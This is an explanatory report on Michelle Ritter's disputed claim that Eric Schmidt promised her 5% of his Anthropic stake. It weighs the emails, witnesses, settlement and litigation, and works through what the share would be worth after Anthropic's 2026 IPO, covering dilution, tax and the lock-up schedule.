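# Michelle Ritter's claim to 5% of Eric Schmidt's Anthropic stake

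## Who is involved and what Ritter claims

Michelle Ritter, a former business and romantic partner of Eric Schmidt, claims that he promised her 5% of his stake in the AI company Anthropic for her work on the investment. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, reportedly owns about 1% of Anthropic's shares. The New York Post published the claim in November 2026, little more than a week before the shares began trading on a stock exchange. The claim is disputed and undecided.

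Ritter claims 5% of Schmidt's stake in Anthropic, not 5% of the company. The press put the value of his whole stake at about $15 billion, which would make her share worth about $750 million. At the same valuation of $1.5 trillion, his stake is about 1% of Anthropic and her claim is to about 0.05%, while 5% of the company would be worth $75 billion. ynet's *רגע לפני ההנפקה* (2026), an Israeli summary of the Post's report, gives the $15 billion and the 5% in a single sentence under the headline, and a hurried reader could easily mistake the $15 billion for the amount in dispute.

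### The people and the companies

Schmidt, 71, was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011 and then chairman, of Google and later of its parent company Alphabet, until 2017. Darmiento reports these details in *Judge sends former Google chief's spying, sexual assault lawsuit to arbitration*, a March 2026 Los Angeles Times article, and gives Schmidt's fortune as about $52 billion, most of it in Alphabet shares.

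Schmidt invests through several vehicles, including his family office, Hillspire. Ritter directs her complaint at both Schmidt and Hillspire. A family office is a private firm that a very rich person or family sets up to manage their money. Its lawyers, accountants and investment staff find deals, negotiate them and keep the books. Hillspire has connections to hundreds of venture investments, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌前CEO施密特持Anthropic约1%股份* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting on Schmidt's wealth, and his AI investments include Anthropic, Mistral AI, Reflection AI and World Labs.

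Ritter, now 32, lives in Los Angeles. When she met Schmidt in 2020, she was studying for graduate degrees in law and business at Columbia University. They became a couple and later founded Steel Perlot, which backed start-ups in AI, cryptocurrency and other fields. It was an incubator, a firm that gives young companies money and advice, usually in exchange for shares. Schmidt put about $100 million into the venture, which later fell apart. Ritter told the Los Angeles Times that Steel Perlot had produced valuable companies, including a financial services firm called Knova, and said of the venture, "I have been paid nothing". Their dispute over Steel Perlot predates her public claim to Anthropic shares and is the subject of much of their litigation.

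Anthropic develops AI models and is best known for the chatbot Claude. *Announcements*, the company's news list, describes it as "an AI safety and research company". Its seven founders include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei. Like most start-ups, Anthropic paid for its early growth through funding rounds, in which a company sells new shares to a group of investors at an agreed price. That price implies a value for the whole company. Early rounds are usually named by letter. Anthropic's Series A, its first large round, raised $124 million in May 2021. The data firm PitchBook estimates that the company was worth $461 million at the time.

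Anthropic named Schmidt among its Series A investors but did not disclose how much he invested or the size of his stake, according to EconoTimes' *Eric Schmidt Joined Anthropic’s $124 Million Series A in 2021* (2026). The figure of about 1% comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, and Anthropic has not confirmed it. The Straits Times' *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt’s 1% Anthropic stake* (2026) reports that he invested tens of millions of dollars. 凤凰网 notes that it is unclear whether he has sold any shares since then. Because Ritter claims a fraction of the stake, any error in the 1% figure would change the $750 million figure proportionally.

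Schmidt also had a connection to Anthropic that did not come through Ritter. *Eric Schmidt’s path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Cami Clark introduced Schmidt to Dario Amodei years before the company existed. This is compatible with Ritter's claim, which rests on work she says she did in the winter of 2020–21 to bring the investment about. She could have negotiated the deal without having made the first introduction. The earlier introduction would, however, count against any suggestion that she found Anthropic for him.

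Newspapers reported the claim when they did because of Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares on a public stock market. Before an IPO, an early investor's shares may be worth billions on paper, but that value is an estimate from the latest funding round, and there are few ways to sell them. After the IPO, the market sets a price every trading day. Insiders and early investors often have to wait some months before selling, but after that a stake such as Schmidt's can be turned into cash.

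### The settlement that came first

Ritter and Schmidt had been in a legal fight for about two years when the Post wrote about Anthropic shares. Their personal relationship ended in 2024, while they were negotiating over what to do with Steel Perlot. That December they signed a financial settlement and arbitration agreement (the "2024 settlement"). Two kinds of terms in such agreements are relevant to her 5% claim.

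A release is a promise to give up legal claims. It can cover a single unpaid invoice or every claim the signer has against the other party, including claims the signer does not yet know about. If Ritter signed a release broad enough to cover her Anthropic claim, she could lose the 5% even if Schmidt explicitly promised it.

In arbitration, the parties agree to have a private judge, called an arbitrator, decide their dispute instead of a court. The decision is binding, and a court can set it aside only on narrow grounds. Hearings and documents usually stay private. An arbitration clause commits the parties to this process, but a release, in which a party gives up legal claims, can leave no dispute to decide.

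In September 2025 Ritter asked the Superior Court in Los Angeles to set the agreement aside. Darmiento quotes her complaint as alleging an "extreme inequality of bargaining power" and calling the arbitration clause "unconscionable", the legal term for a bargain too unfair for a court to enforce. Her amended complaint, filed in November 2025, accused Schmidt of taking the joint venture from her, added allegations of sexual assault and surveillance, and asked for $100 million in damages. That figure is unrelated to the $100 million Schmidt invested in Steel Perlot. Schmidt denies the allegations. His lawyer Patricia Glaser called them "fabricated" and said that Ritter was trying to escape an arbitration already under way over a business dispute. Glaser's reply came a year before the claim to Anthropic shares appeared in the Post, so it addresses the wider case but not the alleged promise.

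### Chronology

- **2020:** Ritter, then a student at Columbia, meets Schmidt.
- **December 2020:** Schmidt asks Ritter and a Hillspire employee to help arrange early money for Anthropic's founders, according to emails that the Post obtained.
- **January 2021:** Ritter corresponds directly with Daniela and Dario Amodei about the investment, according to the same emails.
- **May 2021:** Anthropic raises $124 million in its Series A, with Schmidt among the investors.
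- **2024:** The personal relationship between Ritter and Schmidt ends.
- **December 2024:** They sign the 2024 settlement.
- **September 2025:** Ritter sues in Los Angeles to set the settlement aside.
- **November 2025:** She files the amended complaint and asks for $100 million.
- **March 2026:** Judge Michael Small sends that case to arbitration.
- **April 2026:** Ritter, without a lawyer, files the federal suit, Ritter v. Schmidt, in the US District Court for the Central District of California.
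- **During 2026:** The arbitrator issues an interim award against Ritter, which press reports describe as preliminary.
- **1 June 2026:** Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, as Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, reported that day.
- **20 October 2026:** Newspapers carry Bloomberg's report that Schmidt owns about 1% of Anthropic.
- **Late October 2026:** Anthropic makes its IPO filing public.
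- **10 November 2026:** Anthropic begins its roadshow, the round of presentations to investors that precedes an IPO.
- **About 10 or 11 November 2026:** The New York Post reports Ritter's claim to the 5%.
- **19 November 2026:** Anthropic's shares start trading on the Nasdaq exchange after an IPO that raised a record $81.3 billion, the sum given in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They close at just over $97, or 17% above the IPO price, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. That values the company at $1.3 trillion, as Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, reported.
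- **Early December 2026:** The claim to the 5% is still undecided.

### How the claim became public

The Post based its report on emails from 2020 and 2021, court papers, a statement from Ritter, and anonymous sources. On 11 November two Israeli news sites retold it in Hebrew. mako's *יעלה הון* (2026) is fuller than ynet's version. Both rely on the Post, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm its report. They differ on the value of the stake. mako puts it at almost $10 billion, based on Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May, and ynet at about $15 billion, based on the $1.5 trillion valuation expected at the IPO. On the lower figure, the 5% is worth a little over $480 million.

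The 5% figure appears to come from the unnamed sources. According to mako, people who spoke to the Post said Schmidt had promised Ritter that share of the stake for her work on the investment and had left her without it after they separated. One said Schmidt had repeatedly assured her that he would look after her, and another claimed to have heard him say she would get her part of the Anthropic shares. Neither remark, as mako retells it, includes a percentage.

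Ritter's own statement to the Post was broader. She said Anthropic was one of many deals in which Schmidt and his office had unlawfully withheld shares due to her under contract, and that they were using a private separation as an excuse for not paying for work. mako quotes no percentage from her. The sources describe a series of spoken reassurances, which fits only loosely with her mention of a contract. A spoken agreement can be a contract, so the two accounts may be consistent, but her use of the word does not show that a signed document grants her 5%.

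The alleged promise of 5% reportedly appears neither in Ritter's federal suit nor in the emails. In the suit, she reportedly lists work related to Anthropic among several projects for which she says she received no pay. mako introduces her as suing Schmidt over her share in the Anthropic deal, which sounds like a pending lawsuit for $750 million, but then adds that the court papers don't mention the promised share.

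That difference greatly affects how much money Ritter could receive. Someone who sues for unpaid work asks a court to decide what the work was worth, and a few months spent on one funding round would probably be worth a small fraction of $750 million. Ritter would be entitled to a share of the stake's growth since 2021 only if she was promised a share of the stake itself. A court rules only on the claims in front of it, so the federal judge can't decide whether she is owed 5% unless she has raised the promise somewhere out of public view or adds it to her case.

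Ritter may have raised the 5% claim in filings the public can't see. Her September 2025 complaint was heavily redacted, according to Darmiento, and arbitration papers rarely become public. The Post can confirm only what was in the documents its reporters saw.

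## The evidence of Ritter's work and of the alleged promise

Emails from the winter of 2020–21 show that Ritter worked on Schmidt's investment in Anthropic. The evidence that he promised her 5% of his stake is much weaker. It comes from Ritter and from unnamed people, at least one of them close to her, who spoke more than five years after the deal. Her work doesn't prove that he promised her a share, since people often work hard on an investment without being offered part of it. A modest amount of work wouldn't rule out a promise either, since Schmidt could have offered her a generous share for it.

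### The emails of winter 2020–21

The earliest emails the Post obtained date from December 2020, when Anthropic's seven founders did not yet have a company that could pay them. Schmidt suggested setting up a temporary company with a budget of $1 million. According to ynet, it would pay the founders and cover their computing and cloud bills. Investors sometimes provide such bridge money to keep a team going until a funding round. Schmidt asked Ritter and Amanda Rubin, of his family office Hillspire, to help arrange the temporary company. It is unclear whether anyone ever set it up.

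In this first exchange, the plan is Schmidt's. He was already prepared to spend money on the founders, and he brought Ritter in to help carry it out. They may have discussed Anthropic in person before then, and she may have encouraged him, but the emails don't go back that far.

On 11 December Rubin thanked Ritter for mapping out the key issues in the deal. Even a small bridge arrangement raises awkward questions, such as whether the $1 million is a loan or an early payment for shares, and who owns the work that the founders do while the temporary company is paying them. If Ritter set out issues like these, she was doing what a junior lawyer or an investment associate does for a salary. Rubin's message is probably the best evidence for the work, because Rubin was on Schmidt's side and wrote it years before there was a dispute. But people tend to be generous when thanking someone, so the message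 may overstate Ritter's contribution.

Ritter began writing directly to Daniela Amodei the following month. On 7 January 2021 Ritter told Amodei that, as Eric had said, she was handling the fundraising. This is Ritter's own description of her role, but Amodei could easily have corrected it. The reference to Eric also suggests that Schmidt had already told the founders to deal with Ritter.

It is less clear whose fundraising she meant. Companies normally raise money and investors provide it, so her phrase, taken literally, means that she was helping Anthropic collect money, possibly from other people as well as from Schmidt. mako explains the phrase only as a reference to raising the investment funds. If she was mainly working for the founders, Schmidt could ask why he should be the one to pay her.

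Her next messages read more like those of someone acting for an investor. That same month Daniela Amodei asked to talk to her about the next steps on incorporation and the initial investment. Ritter wanted to know how the seven founders would divide their shares, and what they thought the company was worth before any investors' money came in. This pre-money valuation determines how much of the company an investor gets for a given sum. If investors put $10 million into a company valued at $90 million beforehand, they own 10% of it. At a valuation of $190 million, the same $10 million buys 5%. An investor can see from the split among the founders who will control the company, and whether anyone important has so few shares that they might leave.

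Both are ordinary questions for a competent investor to ask early on. ynet reports the questions but no answers, so it is not known whether Ritter went on to negotiate the valuation or only asked about it.

The next day Dario Amodei offered to speak to Schmidt directly, and Ritter replied that Schmidt was expecting the call. Her supporters could say that she had done the preparatory work and then brought the two decision-makers together. A sceptic could say that Amodei and Schmidt took over as soon as the conversation turned to price, and that Ritter passed on a message. The exchange fits both versions. Knowing what the two men said on the call would help to choose between them, but no account of it has come out.

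The evidence then has a gap of about four months, until Anthropic announced the Series A in May 2021. Much of the work on a funding round happens in the months before the announcement, when investors examine the company, agree on a price and have lawyers draft the share purchase. Ritter may have done all of this for Schmidt, or none of it. The lead investor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, rather than Schmidt. In most rounds the lead investor negotiates the price and the others accept it, so even if Ritter worked on the deal until the end, she may have had little influence over its terms.

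### Her position at the time

Ritter was a graduate student when she wrote these emails, and the press reports give her no job title at Hillspire. An outside adviser would normally have a letter of engagement setting out the work and the fee, but none has surfaced for Ritter's work on Anthropic. Without one, Schmidt could say that she was helping her partner, as couples often do, and that neither of them expected him to pay her.

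Some evidence suggests that business was part of the relationship from the start. According to *Former Google chief sued by ex-partner* (Darmiento, 2025), Ritter says that when she met Schmidt, she wanted to pitch him an investment in a sports technology start-up she was developing. *Vanity Affair* (Jeans and Emerson, 2023) describes Steel Perlot as a venture that blurred the line between Schmidt's professional and personal life.

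That blurring makes the emails harder to interpret. Rubin thanked Ritter as one would thank a colleague, and the Amodeis treated her as Schmidt's representative. None of them had any reason to discuss what she would get for her work. A promise of part of the stake would explain why a law and business student spent part of her winter on Schmidt's deal without a fee, but so would affection, ambition or a wish for experience. The unpaid work is therefore only slight evidence of a promise.

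### The Reinhardt declaration

The strongest description of Ritter's role comes from Elijah Reinhardt, an entrepreneur at Steel Perlot. In a signed declaration supporting her claims in the suit against Schmidt, he called her the main driving force behind the Anthropic investment, ynet reports. A declaration is a written statement of fact for a court, normally signed under penalty of perjury in American federal courts, so Reinhardt is taking a legal risk that an anonymous newspaper source is not.

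His statement goes well beyond the emails, though, and its basis is unclear. To know that Ritter was the main force behind the investment, he would have to know why Schmidt invested. He might have learned this from watching the deal happen, from Schmidt, or from Ritter herself. A remark by Schmidt crediting her with the deal would be strong evidence, while Ritter's own account would add little to what she already says.

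If Reinhardt met Ritter through Steel Perlot, he may have arrived too late to see any of the work in the emails. Jeans and Emerson said in 2023 that Schmidt had been backing Steel Perlot for two years, which puts its beginnings in 2021, quite possibly after the Series A had closed. Reinhardt could also have known Ritter earlier. A lawyer for Schmidt would want to ask him about this first, and no public report describes anyone having done so.

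If Reinhardt's declaration was among the court papers in which the Post found no mention of the 5%, then he vouched for Ritter's work without mentioning the alleged promise. He may not have known about it. Still, he is the only witness on her side named in the press reports, and he does not seem to support the most valuable part of her claim.

### The earlier introduction through Cami Clark

Three weeks before the Post's article, Osmonbekov traced Schmidt's investment back to Cami Clark, who introduced Schmidt to Dario Amodei and later married Amodei. The account draws on Wall Street Journal reporting and does not mention Ritter. Schmidt visited the couple's apartment in 2018, more than two years before the emails begin.

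According to that article's headline, Schmidt's path to his Anthropic fortune "began with an introduction". That is probably true in the sense of who met whom first, but a visit in 2018 does not explain an investment in 2021. Schmidt must have known many people who started companies, and he did not put tens of millions of dollars into all of them. Somebody still had to work out how to pay the founders in December 2020, ask about the shares and the valuation, and see the investment through, and the emails show Ritter doing some of this work.

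Investors distinguish between finding a deal, which they call sourcing, and carrying it out. Schmidt himself proposed the temporary company, which is a further sign that Ritter did not source this deal.

This distinction affects how much her contribution was worth. If Schmidt had never heard of Anthropic, and Ritter found it and talked him into investing, the whole gain would be fairly directly due to her, and 5% of it might look like a modest reward. If he already knew Amodei and had decided to help, he would probably have invested without her, and Rubin and other staff at Hillspire could have asked the same questions. In that case, Ritter would have saved him some time and perhaps improved the arrangement, which would more usually be paid for with a fee.

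Reinhardt's phrase is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the earlier introduction. Ritter could still have been the main driving force if Schmidt was interested but hesitant, or too busy to follow through, and she kept pushing. But nothing in the emails suggests that he was hesitating in December 2020.

A smaller contribution by Ritter makes it somewhat less likely that Schmidt promised her 5%, but it doesn't rule it out. People sometimes promise more than the help they received was worth, particularly to someone they are close to.

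### The accounts of the promise

The Post's report contains several descriptions of what Schmidt promised, and they are not the same.

| Speaker | The promise as described | How the speaker knows |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed sources, in mako's summary of the claim | 5% of the stake, for her work on the investment | Not stated |
| A source familiar with Ritter's claims | He would take care of her when it came to her part of the investment's value | Apparently from Ritter |
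| A source close to Ritter | She would get her part of the Anthropic shares | Says they heard Schmidt say it in Los Angeles |
| Ritter, on the record | A part due to her under contract, in Anthropic and many other deals | Her own account |

The source who speaks of repeated assurances seems to be passing on what Ritter says. mako describes this person as familiar with her claims, and ynet writes that a source told the Post what Ritter maintains. If so, the source adds no independent evidence. The account suggests, though, that Ritter had told somebody else the same story before it appeared in a newspaper. That person would be a useful witness if they heard about the promise in 2021, but not if they heard about it in October 2026, with the IPO a few weeks away.

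The assurance is also very vague. If Schmidt told Ritter he would take care of her, he might have meant a share of the investment, a job, a home or money for her company, Steel Perlot, which he later funded. The source connects the words to Ritter's part of the Anthropic investment, which narrows their meaning, but that connection may be the source's own interpretation. Whether such vague words could bind him is a legal question for later.

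The person who claims to have heard Schmidt in Los Angeles helps Ritter's case much more. This source gives a specific city, where the couple lived together for a time, and a specific subject, the Anthropic shares. Schmidt reportedly said that she would get *her* part of the shares, which sounds like a reference to something the two of them had already agreed. But the word "her" is weak evidence, because mako and ynet are both translating the Post's English into Hebrew, and the Post is reporting a source's memory of a conversation.

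Neither site gives a date for the conversation. If Schmidt said this in January 2021, while Ritter was working on the deal, it would support her account that the shares were payment for the work. If he said it in 2023, it would look more like a gift, or reassurance to a partner worried about money. A court or arbitrator would take into account that the source is close to Ritter, though that doesn't make the story false.

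The source's anonymity is the larger problem. American courts generally let a witness repeat what the opposing party said, so someone who heard Schmidt make the promise could testify to it. Courts are much less willing to hear from a witness who knows of the promise only from Ritter. The Los Angeles source could therefore be an important witness in a hearing, but only if they gave their name and answered questions about when the conversation took place, who else was there and exactly what Schmidt said.

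Ritter's own statement to the Post differs from all of these in mentioning a contract and many deals. She also said in it that Schmidt and his team thought they were above the law. The Hebrew word mako uses for what they denied her means a part or portion, not specifically shares of stock. She could be claiming Anthropic shares, or a cut of the profit when Schmidt sells his.

Ritter's reference to many deals, and her use of the word "contract", would also make sense if Schmidt or Hillspire had agreed to give her a percentage of the profit on every deal she worked on. Firms that invest other people's money usually reward those who run the investments this way, with what is called carried interest, and some family offices do the same for their staff. A claim based on such an arrangement would differ from the one in the headlines, which is about a promise concerning Anthropic in particular.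 It would also raise a question of timing, because an agreement that the two made as part of Steel Perlot might not cover an investment that Schmidt had already made.

### The missing figure

The absence of the 5% figure from the emails counts for much less against Ritter than its absence from the court papers.

The emails would be unlikely to mention the alleged promise even if Schmidt made it. Ritter had no reason to tell Rubin or the Amodeis about it, and Schmidt had no reason to copy them in on an offer to her. As a couple, they could easily have agreed on it in conversation. The exchanges that have come out also stop in January 2021, before Schmidt had bought any Series A shares. The lack of any mention would be stronger evidence against the promise if the Post had seen years of private messages between the couple, but the emails that ynet and mako describe are mostly business correspondence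 about setting up the investment.

The figure's absence from the court papers is harder to explain. People who sue usually list everything they think they are owed, and Ritter's federal complaint is broad. It has fifteen causes of action, according to *A Public-Record Dossier* (2026), a website that lists filings in the case, and the court issued summonses to twelve defendants. When she filed it in April 2026, Anthropic was one of the most valuable private companies in the world, so 5% of the stake was already worth a very large sum. It is odd that she would complain there about unpaid work on Anthropic but leave out a promise of part of the stake.

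Ritter may have left out the 5% because she represented herself, and people who do so often omit things that a lawyer would put first. She may have thought that it belonged in the private arbitration. Or she may have worked out the percentage later, from a looser promise of "her part". The last explanation would hurt her most, because the size of her claim depends entirely on the percentage.

In May 2021 Schmidt's whole investment was in the tens of millions of dollars, so 5% of it was worth between about $1 million and $5 million. For a rich man to offer that to a partner who had helped with the deal would have been generous but not remarkable. It seems extraordinary today because Anthropic's value has risen so much since. The lower value at the time makes the promise easier to believe and helps to explain why neither of them might have written it down. But it is not evidence that he made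 the promise, because the same would be true of a promise of 2% or 10%.

### Replies from Schmidt's side

Schmidt, Hillspire and Anthropic appear to have made no widely reported reply to the claim to the 5%. Their earlier statements concern other matters. When Osmonbekov wrote about Schmidt's expected windfall from the stake in October 2026, before the Post's report, a spokesperson for Schmidt declined to comment on the record and Anthropic did not respond. Soap Central's *What allegations has Michelle Ritter made against ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt?* quotes Schmidt's lawyers as calling an earlier complaint by Ritter "demonstrably false" and an abuse of the courts, but nobody has reported that the complaint included the alleged promise.

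The lack of a reply should not be read as an admission, because Schmidt is in litigation with Ritter and lawyers routinely tell clients in litigation not to talk to reporters. The terms of an arbitration may also prevent both sides from discussing it.

His silence leaves it unclear what he disputes. He might deny ever discussing a share of the Anthropic investment with her. He might agree that he said he would look after her but deny that this had anything to do with Anthropic. Or he might accept that he made some promise about the shares but say that the 2024 settlement dealt with it. If he denies the conversation altogether, the Los Angeles source would be the most important witness. If he disputes only what his words meant, the messages between the two of them would matter more.

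### Evidence that could settle the matter

A written agreement would settle most of the dispute. Ritter says she had a contract, and if any of it is in writing, she presumably has a copy or can describe it. It would not have to name Anthropic, since a general agreement giving her a percentage of the deals she worked on would be enough if it covered investments made in early 2021.

Failing that, private messages between Ritter and Schmidt are the most likely place to find the figure. Texts from the months around the Series A would be the most useful, but later ones could help too. If Schmidt had promised her 5% of his stake, it would be natural for one of them to mention it as Anthropic raised money at higher and higher valuations after 2021. Years of messages about Anthropic that never mention her share would count heavily against her claim.

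Hillspire's records could help either side, because a family office keeps track of who is entitled to what so that it can pay them and handle the tax. If Schmidt holds the shares through a partnership and made Ritter a partner in it, the partnership would normally have sent her a tax form every year. A bare promise to pay her later would not have produced one. The records would also show whether Schmidt gave other people a percentage of the deals they worked on, and whether 5% was a usual figure. Hillspire is a defendant in the federal suit, so Ritter could ask for these documents if the case reaches discovery, when each side has to hand over relevant evidence. The arbitrator may already have seen some of them.

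The correspondence from 2024 may be the most revealing evidence. Ritter and Schmidt negotiated over money for part of that year, when Anthropic was already worth many billions of dollars. If she asked for her part of the Anthropic stake then, she made the claim long before the IPO gave anyone a reason to invent it. If she listed what he owed her but left out Anthropic, the alleged promise of 5% would be much harder to believe.

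Rubin could say more than anyone else about how much of the work Ritter did between January and May 2021, and whether Hillspire thought it would have to pay her. The Amodeis could say whom they dealt with, though they would have no obvious reason to know about a private promise. The only people to ask about the promise itself are Ritter, Schmidt and the source who says they heard Schmidt make it. Because Ritter's state case is in arbitration, any of the three who testify under oath may well do so in private.

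## What 5% of the stake would be worth, and what the IPO changes

At the share price of early December 2026, 5% of Schmidt's stake would be worth about $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion if he owns around 1% of Anthropic. The range is wide because nobody has said which of two share counts the 1% refers to.

### Where the 1% comes from

Bloomberg's sources asked for anonymity because they weren't authorised to discuss private matters, according to The Straits Times, which carried the October story. They presumably knew about the stake through their work, which makes the figure more reliable than a rumour, but Schmidt and Anthropic declined to comment. The sources gave only a rough sum for Schmidt's original investment, and it is still unclear whether he has sold any shares since.

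A source could also fairly describe a holding of either 0.8% or 1.2% as "around 1%". At a company value of $1.5 trillion, the 5% would be worth $600 million if Schmidt owns 0.8% and $900 million if he owns 1.2%.

### The basic calculation

The press figures come from one multiplication:

company value × 1% × 5%

This is the same as dividing the company's value by 2,000. Anthropic sold its shares in the IPO at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Two weeks later, during trading on 3 December, the shares stood at $122.14 (ABC Bourse, 2026, *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%*), which valued the company at nearly $2.2 trillion.

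| Company value | Basis | The stake | The 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $965 billion | Funding round of May 2026 | $9.65 billion | $483 million |
| $1.5 trillion | IPO price, $83 a share | $15 billion | $750 million |
| $2 trillion | Top of investors' estimates in October | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| Nearly $2.2 trillion | Trading on 3 December 2026 | Nearly $22 billion | Nearly $1.1 billion |

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and rose as high as $114.99. CBS News reported that this briefly took the company's value above $2 trillion, an estimate that had looked too high when Anthropic set its IPO price.

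### Counting shares instead

Now that the shares trade, Schmidt's stake can be valued more accurately by multiplying the share price by the number of shares he owns. That number isn't public, and the press valuations that could help estimate it conflict. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) gave the company's value at the $83 price as $1.5 trillion. Bhuiyan gave its value at that day's close of just over $97 as $1.3 trillion, which is $200 billion less even though the shares had risen by 17%.

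The two valuations use different share counts. About 13.4 billion shares were outstanding after the IPO, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), an opinion piece based on the final prospectus. Those shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at $83 each and about $1.3 trillion at $97. A value of $1.5 trillion at $83 implies about 18 billion shares. The larger count presumably includes shares not yet issued, such as those employees can buy through stock options and those lenders can take in exchange for their notes.

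Schmidt's 1% could refer to either share count. The prospectus uses the smaller one for large holders. For example, Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of about 13.3 billion. But Bloomberg multiplied the 1% by $965 billion, and valuations in private rounds normally include options and similar rights, which suggests the larger count. Schmidt would have about 134 million shares on the smaller count and about 180 million on the larger, so Ritter would be claiming 6.7 million or 9 million.

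The difference is worth nearly $200 million at the IPO price, and more at later prices. The share price fell to $73.85 in the week after the IPO and recovered to close at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

| Date | Share price | The 5% as 6.7 million shares | The 5% as 9 million shares |
|---|---|---|---|
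| IPO price | $83 | $560 million | $750 million |
| 19 November, close | $97 | $650 million | $880 million |
| 20 November, close | $88.30 | $590 million | $800 million |
| Low in the following week | $73.85 | $490 million | $670 million |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $710 million | $960 million |
| 3 December, during trading | $122.14 | $820 million | $1.1 billion |

On either count, the claim's value rose by more than $300 million from the November low to 3 December. The shares peaked slightly higher that day, at a record $123.18, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

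### How a larger holding could shrink to 1%

Schmidt almost certainly owned more than 1% of Anthropic in 2021. A hypothetical $30 million investment would have bought him about 6.5% of the company at PitchBook's valuation of $461 million. If that valuation excludes the $124 million raised in the Series A, the company was worth $585 million after the round, and his share would have been about 5.1%.

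Dilution would explain much, and perhaps all, of the fall to 1%. When a company issues new shares to investors or employees, existing holders keep their shares but own a smaller percentage of the company. If a company with 100 shares issues another 25, each existing holder's percentage falls by a fifth. Seven issues in a row, each increasing the share count by a quarter, would reduce 5.1% to just under 1.1%.

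Anthropic's largest rounds have diluted its owners less than one might expect, because investors paid such high prices. The $65 billion it raised in May 2026 bought less than 7% of a company valued at $965 billion. Most of the dilution probably came from earlier rounds, when the same sum bought far more of the company, and from shares for staff.

The founders' wealth suggests that dilution has been heavy. The Straits Times puts it at $8 billion each at the $965 billion valuation, or about 0.8% of the company for each founder and less than 6% for all seven. Founders usually still own most of a company after its first large round. Some of the decline in the founders' share may be due to sales or gifts, but a fall from 5% or 6% to 1% would not be surprising for an investor who had never sold a share. At 1%, Schmidt would now own slightly more of Anthropic than any one of its founders.

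The IPO diluted Schmidt's stake again. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that the offering and a simultaneous private sale to large companies raised $119.5 billion. At $83 a share, this is about 1.44 billion shares, or nearly 11% of those outstanding afterwards. If all of them were new, and Schmidt owned exactly 1% of the outstanding shares in October, he would now own about 0.9%. Amazon also has notes that it can convert into roughly 1.5 billion more shares, though a cap currently prevents it from converting all of them.

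Dilution is also why Schmidt's investment has grown by a much smaller multiple than the company's valuation. Osmonbekov noted that at $2 trillion, Anthropic would be worth more than 4,300 times PitchBook's 2021 figure. A $30 million investment that had become 1% of the company would then be worth $20 billion, about 670 times the amount invested.

The value of Ritter's claim depends partly on whether Schmidt's stake shrank through dilution or through sales. If he promised her 5% of his stake, dilution would have reduced her part along with his, and the basic formula already accounts for that. But if, for example, he sold half his shares some years ago and the 1% is what he has left, Ritter could ask for 5% of the money from that sale as well as 5% of the remaining shares. She could also argue that he sold only his own shares and still holds all of hers. Her claim would then be to twice as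 many shares, worth $1.5 billion at the IPO valuation instead of $750 million. No public evidence shows that he sold any.

### Shares, profit or proceeds

How much Schmidt would have to pay, and when, depends on whether the alleged promise was for shares or a cut of the money.

With the stake at $15 billion, 5% of the shares is worth $750 million. If the promise was 5% of the profit, Schmidt could first deduct what he paid, which would reduce Ritter's part by only $1.5 million on the illustrative cost of $30 million. In 2021, when the shares were worth about what he had paid for them, the same deduction would have left her almost nothing.

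Tax matters much more. A wealthy American who sells long-held shares pays federal tax of up to 23.8% on the gain. If Schmidt sold the whole stake for $15 billion, he would have about $11.4 billion left, and 5% of that is about $570 million. If he also owed California's top rate of 13.3%, which depends mainly on where he lives for tax purposes, the 5% would come to about $470 million. Ritter would also owe tax, probably at a higher rate, because the United States generally taxes payment for work as ordinary income.

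If Schmidt promised Ritter 5% of the proceeds, he would owe her nothing until he sold, and he might keep the shares for decades. A promise of the shares themselves would more naturally have entitled her to them when he bought them, or at least once he could transfer them. A promise of shares would therefore be better for Ritter in both amount and timing, but once she got the shares, she would bear the loss if their price fell.

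### The public price and the lock-up

Even with a public price, the two sides could disagree about which day's price to use. The shares have ranged from under $75 to over $120 within two weeks, so the choice of day could change the claim's value by several hundred million dollars. The right day would depend on the remedy a court or arbitrator ordered.

The IPO also makes it easier for Schmidt to raise the money, although probably not until his lock-up ends. A lock-up bars early investors from selling for a set period, so that they don't push down the price by selling many shares at once. Many lock-ups last 180 days and end all at once, but Anthropic chose to release shares in stages. Its lock-up agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including some that holders have yet to receive, and very probably cover Schmidt's.

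Non-founder directors and officers, and current and former employees and consultants, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first trading day. There is no sign that Schmidt belongs to this group. Other holders have to wait until 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the date of the prospectus, subject to caps and conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), which describes the filing of 10 November. MarketWatch gives the dates and amounts from the final version:

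- **15 December 2026:** up to 303 million shares
- **5 January 2027:** another 303 million
- **19 January 2027:** 353 million
- **2 February 2027:** another 353 million
- **Second full trading day after the results for 2026:** 1.7 billion
- **Over the following year:** the rest, in steps after each earnings report

These are totals for all the holders covered, and Schmidt's own allowance isn't public. The four releases up to 2 February add up to 1.3 billion shares, or about 8.5% of those under lock-up. The caps may well differ between groups of holders, but if they applied evenly, Schmidt could sell about 8.5% of his shares by then, which is more than the 5% that Ritter claims.

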